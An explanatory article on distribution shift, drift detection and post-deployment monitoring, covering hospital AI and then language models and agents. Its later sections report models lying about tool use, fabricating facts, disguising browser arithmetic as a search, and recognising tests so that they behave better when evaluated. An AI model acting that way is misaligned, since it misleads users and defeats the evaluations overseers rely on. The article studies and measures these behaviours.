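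Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy either. They point out that even correct alerts can disrupt a hospital that is short of resources, and that procedures designed for bacterial sepsis may not suit patients with COVID-19. Michigan may well have been right to switch off the alerts. But although this case is often given as an example of harmful shift, the published evidence shows only that the model's outputs changed, not how much its error rose.

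Most of the causes that Finlayson and colleagues list are more routine than a pandemic. A more sensitive blood test can change what a positive result means, a software update can redefine a variable, and higher payments for treating sepsis can lead hospitals to record it more often. Staff may know about such changes before they affect the data, so Finlayson and colleagues recommend that IT departments report them to whoever oversees the models, and that doctors and nurses have an easy way to report odd results.

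### What X-ray monitors registered when COVID-19 arrived

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, compared drift detectors with performance monitoring at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. They used 239,235 chest X-rays from 2016 to 2020 and a model for detecting 14 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart.

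One detector compared embeddings of the images, another compared the model's outputs, and a third combined the two. All three used MMD with a permutation test. To test for shift during the pandemic, Kore and colleagues compared 500 images from a 30-day period with 500 from an earlier period, with a 30-day gap between them. When there were too few images, they lengthened the period.

The combined detector flagged both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The model's AUC, averaged over the findings, hardly changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that performance monitoring is a poor way to detect drift. An evaluator who cares about error could instead conclude that the detector raised an alarm over a shift that did no measurable harm.

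The stable AUC doesn't establish that the shift was harmless. COVID-19 wasn't one of the 14 findings, so the AUC shows only that the model still ranked images about as well for those findings. It doesn't measure how useful they were for patients with a new disease. The labels also came from software that reads radiologists' reports. If the pandemic changed how radiologists wrote, the labels could have become less reliable without anyone noticing.

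Averaging can also hide harm. When Kore and colleagues simulated a change in the share of patients from each hospital site, the average scores moved by less than 3%. The scores for individual findings moved more, but they were also noisy.

The detectors missed some changes in patients' age and sex. The combined detector flagged an increase in patients aged 18 to 35 when their share of the images rose from 6% to about 11%, but it flagged an increase in patients over 65 only when their share rose from 62% to about 73%. Kore and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. With 4,000 images in each set, the detector flagged an increase in male patients only after the researchers had replaced 40% of the new images with images of men. With 500 images, it never flagged the increase. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

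Kore and colleagues also show how drift detection can keep a hospital from measuring a model's performance on an unrepresentative sample. Suppose a hospital checks the model on 90 men and 10 women each month, because nine in ten of its patients are men, and finds 7 mistakes among the men and 2 among the women. The measured error is 9%. If nine in ten patients are now women and the hospital still checks 90 men and 10 women, it will still measure 9%, although the true error is about 19%. A detector that compares patients' characteristics over time would show that the sample needs to change.

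Researchers have since tried other monitors in radiology. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a 2026 paper on chest X-rays, mentions one that uses control charts to look for unusual inputs and another that combines several monitors to check a model that detects bleeding in the brain. The paper considers what has changed, and what a hospital should do, when monitors of the images disagree with monitors of the model's outputs. It notes that current guidance calls for hospitals to decide in advance how they will respond to an alarm.

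### What the US regulator asks

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has asked the public for evidence on how to monitor AI after release. According to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the agency issued the request on September 30, 2025, and accepted comments until December 1.

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) says developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It says changes in clinical practice, patients, data inputs and infrastructure could worsen performance. The FDA asks hospitals and companies which measures they use, where their data come from, how they combine automated monitoring with expert review, and how doctors' use of a device affects its performance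 over time. It is most interested in methods already widely used with real patients.

The request asks what should trigger a closer evaluation and how organisations define and respond to a decline in performance. The answers would determine whether a case like the Canadian X-rays, where the images clearly changed but the AUC stayed stable, calls for any action. The request is for discussion only and proposes no rules. It doesn't recommend a distance or a statistical test, or set a limit on how far performance may fall.

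The FDA also uses "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" for the same thing. One example it gives of managing drift is detecting changes in inputs and outputs. Such monitoring could have detected the extra sepsis alerts in 2020.

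## How do these measures apply to language models and agents?

A hospital can compare this month's X-rays with the images its model learned from, but users of a language model usually can't compare their prompts with its training data, because developers train these models on vast collections of text that they often don't disclose. Comparing the prompts in an evaluation with the prompts people send in practice is often more useful.

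The problems that hospitals have with drift and missing labels also affect language models. For NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They list detecting drift and the lack of good ground truth (correct answers to compare with the model's) among the barriers to checking that a system still works as intended. They also found that practitioners lack agreed baselines and thresholds for action. These are practitioners' views, and Rao and colleagues didn't test any of the methods they mention.

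### Evaluation prompts and real prompts

Researchers outside the AI companies often take real user prompts from WildChat, a dataset of a million ChatGPT conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the conversations by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share them. An evaluator can sort real prompts and test prompts into topics and compare the share of prompts in each topic, measure the distance between the two sets' embeddings, or train a domain classifier to tell the sets apart.

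An evaluator who knows the topic shares can correct a benchmark score by importance weighting, which here means weighting each topic's score by its share of real prompts. If a model succeeds at 90% of maths questions and 60% of writing tasks, it scores 84% on a benchmark that is 80% maths, but only 66% on real prompts that are 20% maths. The correction assumes that the benchmark's writing tasks are as hard as the ones people bring.

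Companies can measure what share of private conversations covers each topic. Anthropic's tool Clio, for example, reports aggregate patterns of use instead of individual chats. According to Rao and colleagues, Clio's developers warn that these patterns may not hold for other AI systems and that the tool can't show for certain what a user intended.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared 9,089 real chatbot queries with AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests used to test whether a model refuses. The benchmark prompts had an average embedding similarity of 0.19 to each other and 0.055 to the real queries. A method based on word counts gave nearly the same figures.

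That gap is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it looks, because real queries cover so many subjects that two random ones probably have little in common either. A distance such as MMD would account for this variety. On the study's distance measure, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries. According to the study, its real queries represent ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still be close to what attackers send.

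Benchmarks differ from real requests in style as well as subject. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) points out that prominent benchmarks tend to contain formal prompts that resemble standardised tests, while real requests are often informal or ambiguous. Results can also change when people use the model, even if the questions are identical. *ChatBench* (2025) compared a model answering questions alone with people answering the same questions with the model's help. The model's accuracy when working alone did not predict the accuracy of people using it, although any distance between the two sets of questions would have been zero.

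Some developers approximate real use more closely by having a second language model play the user. According to *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), such a simulator can err by doing things that real users rarely do or by omitting things they do. Most of the simulators it compared behaved alike. Combinations of simulators with complementary behaviour came closer to real users than the individual simulators did.

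### Later months, other users and other places

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) tested whether distances between prompts correlate with worse answers. They fine-tuned three small open models on WildChat prompts from one period, user group or place, and tested them on prompts from another. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether each model's answers were better or worse than those of a copy fine-tuned on prompts like the test prompts.

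Their main distance measure was MAUVE, which sorts embeddings into clusters and compares how much of each dataset falls into each cluster. A value of 1 means the datasets match, and values near 0 mean they differ greatly.

| What differed | MAUVE | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random samples) | 0.96 | – | – |
| Time period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 88% | 2% |
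| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Within the time comparison, both the distance and the loss rate rose as the time gap between training and test prompts grew. Across the rows, however, the distance predicts the loss rate poorly. Different user groups were slightly more alike than different periods, yet models mismatched by user group lost twice as often as those mismatched by period.

The experiment's design partly explains this result, because both models in the time comparison were trained on the earlier months, while the models in the other comparisons were trained on different groups or places. A win rate of 1% or 2% is still surprising for two copies of a model that differ only in whose conversations they were trained on. Better training answers in some groups can't explain it, because every pair of groups was compared in both directions. The result needs repeating, preferably with human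 judges.

The distance between places may also be partly an artefact. Seegmiller and Preum say they kept only English prompts, but one of their representative prompts from Paris is in French. They also found that frequent users often repeat one template, so a few such users could make a place look distinctive.

### Test questions in the training data

A small distance between test data and deployment data is usually reassuring, but closeness to the training data can inflate a model's score, because the model can memorise a benchmark's questions and answers if they appear in its training text. If a model has memorised the answers to 20% of the questions and gets 60% of the others right, it scores 68%, but it would score 60% on new questions of the same kind. The old and new questions could match perfectly in subject, wording and length, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

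In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of arithmetic problems that imitated the popular public benchmark GSM8K, to test whether models would do as well on new problems. Several families of models scored lower on GSM1k, while the strongest models of the time did about as well on both sets. The researchers had matched the sets on features such as the number of steps in a solution and how often people solved the problems. Otherwise, a lower score might only have meant that the new problems were harder, as with ImageNetV2.

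Newly written problems can also enter training data once someone publishes them, so some evaluators keep theirs private. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a test set that combines real prompts, expert-written prompts and synthetic ones. The evaluators aim to keep 65% of it fixed so that results stay comparable over time, and to refresh the rest as the subject changes. They publish their methods but not their prompts, to stop companies from tuning models to the prompts. This also keeps outsiders from checking how well the prompts match real use.

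### Forecasts from real conversations

A company with its own chat logs can build an evaluation directly from them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. They draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model writes the next answer.
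3. A grader, itself a language model, checks each answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lies about using a tool.
4. The share of bad answers is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks real answers from the new model.

They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

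| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 over several releases. But its forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum but presents this as a search, was too low by a factor of 21.

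Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with OpenAI's usual test, a set of hard prompts that had caused failures in earlier models. Over three releases, the rate of a given kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The forecasts predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the hard prompts did so in seven. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they produced no failures from any model and so could not show a change.

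An even simpler forecast is that the rates won't change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed most, but an evaluator doesn't know in advance which categories those will be.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own deployment, so the prompts could not cause any difference from the real rates. Most of the largest errors remained, which means they came from differences between the simulation and the live service. If the simulation had been perfect, the change in prompts would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for similar models released months apart, but they warn against assuming the same when a model gains major new abilities and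 people start using it differently.

OpenAI tested its own method on private data, so outsiders can't repeat the main experiment. The researchers finalized the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected mistakes in the figures for both comparison methods. The method also misses rare failures, and OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

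Outsiders can run a version of it with WildChat, which is public. On average, Williams and colleagues' forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 with WildChat prompts and 1.75 with recent private ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that errors with WildChat were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and about two thirds of the conversations sampled for that paper have at most two user messages, so it contains little that resembles a long task with tools.

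### Model judges in place of labels

A request for a cover letter has many good answers rather than one correct label, so evaluators often ask a language model to judge each answer. Seegmiller and Preum used this approach, as did Williams and colleagues. These verdicts replace labels, and the judge's error rate may change when the answers change.

Suppose a judge flags 90% of bad answers and 5% of good ones. If 2% of answers are bad, it flags 6.7% of all answers. A new model then gives bad answers 4% of the time, but it writes so fluently that the judge flags only half of them. The judge now flags 6.8% of all answers, almost the same rate as before, even though the share of bad answers has doubled.

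Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that a judge's verdicts can depend on which model wrote the text. They had six models judge whether conversations, some from each of the six, came from a test or from real use. All of them came from real use, but which model wrote the answers explained 11% of the variation in the verdicts. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the most like real use, and the judges showed little preference for their own company's models. The experiment didn't test judgments of answer quality, but those could be just as sensitive to style.

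Repeating a ranking with a second judge model only partly tests whether the result depends on the judge. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies with one OpenAI judge and then with another, and only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. But the two judges could share a bias towards OpenAI's models, a risk that Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge for their main judge.

The accuracy of the forecasts also depends on what the judge can read. Outside evaluators usually see a model's answers but not its reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the judge, the average error of the forecasts for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but for concealed uncertainty it roughly tripled. A confident answer gives the judge little sign that the reasoning behind it was very uncertain.

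Human labels for a random sample of recent answers can correct a rate estimated from a judge's labels, as with any predicted labels. The sample has to come from the new model's answers, because the judge's accuracy on the old model's answers may no longer apply.

### Agents that change their own inputs

An agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, partly creates its own inputs, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph. If a coding agent deletes a file it needs, it will next see error messages that a more careful agent would not have caused. The initial request can still be ordinary, so an evaluator who compares only the requests will see no shift.

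Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010 for systems that learn by imitating an expert. Suppose such a system makes a mistake in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets. A mistake can lead to situations the expert never met, where the system hasn't learned what to do. Over a task of T steps, the number of mistakes can in the worst case grow in proportion to T²ε rather than Tε, because a mistake can happen at any step and cause mistakes at every later step.

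For example, if an agent makes mistakes at a rate of 1% per step and each mistake affects only its own step, a 100-step task has one wrong step on average. If every step after the first mistake is also wrong, the average is 37. For a 20-step task, the averages are 0.2 and 2. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will stay much closer to the lower figures, so its ability to recover may matter more than its per-step error rate.

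Logs from an older agent are less useful as reference data because a new agent may take actions that lead to situations the old one never encountered. The evaluator also cannot run an unreleased agent on live systems to see what happens, because it might cause the harm she is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues instead used a language model to simulate the tools. They started from about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had a new model redo the last turn of each, with the simulator generating the tools' responses. Another model was then shown a real and a simulated version and had to pick the real one. When the simulator had no extra help, the judging model wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool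 responses and read-only network services.

This test works like a domain classifier, and a better classifier might still find differences. The simulation also redoes only the last turn, so it can show mistakes compounding across the actions within that turn but not over a longer series of exchanges with the user.

### Tests that a model can recognise

A model can detect differences between test prompts and real ones that an evaluator misses. If the model then behaves better in tests, the test results will be too optimistic. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use **evaluation awareness**.

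According to Li and colleagues, Needham and colleagues were the first to systematically measure how well language models distinguish test transcripts from real ones, in a 2025 study of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best models had an AUC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' transcripts for rating test transcripts as more test-like than real ones. Li and colleagues' own benchmark has 746 transcripts, and 12 newer models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on it. In each of three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

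The cues that distinguish tests from real conversations can be obvious. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify whole conversations, and it labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% of conversations in each group of conventional tests. It mostly relied on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

All these figures measure what a model can do when asked, not what it does unprompted. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six open models for a signal that separates test prompts from WildChat prompts. At each model's best layer, the signal had an AUC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign that the model had recognised it as a test, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers did.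 An evaluator who reads only the answers could therefore miss the signal. The signal may partly reflect subject and style, because WildChat differs from maths and honesty tests in many ways.

Some evidence suggests that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals of this recognition and changed the model's behaviour on safety tests. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one frontier model because its output mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

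A model can behave differently in tests only if something in its inputs reveals that it is being tested, so the natural remedy is to make test inputs realistic. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of OpenAI's simulated conversations as tests, and almost the same share of real ones. This is good evidence that the simulation contained few obvious cues, assuming the model answered honestly and as well as it could. Li and colleagues note that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested this assumption.

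### A new model or new prompts?

When a company uses a language model through a provider, the model's error rate can change even if customers ask the same kinds of questions as before. The provider may have released a new version or altered the model's hidden instructions or tools. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants had trouble keeping up with vendors' rapid releases. Measures of input distance can't detect changes the provider makes, just as they can't detect concept shift.

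To separate the two causes, the company can run old and new prompts through both versions. The error rates in this example are invented.

| | Old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 4% | 7% |
| New version | 3% | 6% |

The company's error rises from 4% to 6% because its customers' requests have become harder, but the company might blame the new version. The new version is better than the old one on both sets of prompts, so going back would raise the error to 7%.

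Providers often retire old versions, so the company should save a fixed set of prompts and the answers it received. It can then run the new version on the saved prompts and compare 4% with 3%, even if it can no longer measure the 7%. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the company needs several answers per prompt or a large set of prompts. It should also have the judge grade the saved answers again, since the provider may have updated the judge too.

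A model's behaviour can also change between releases. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly misbehaviour rates and found that, for the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. Changes in how people used the model and updates to its hidden instructions may each have caused some of this variation. A company that tests only when it releases a new model would miss these changes.
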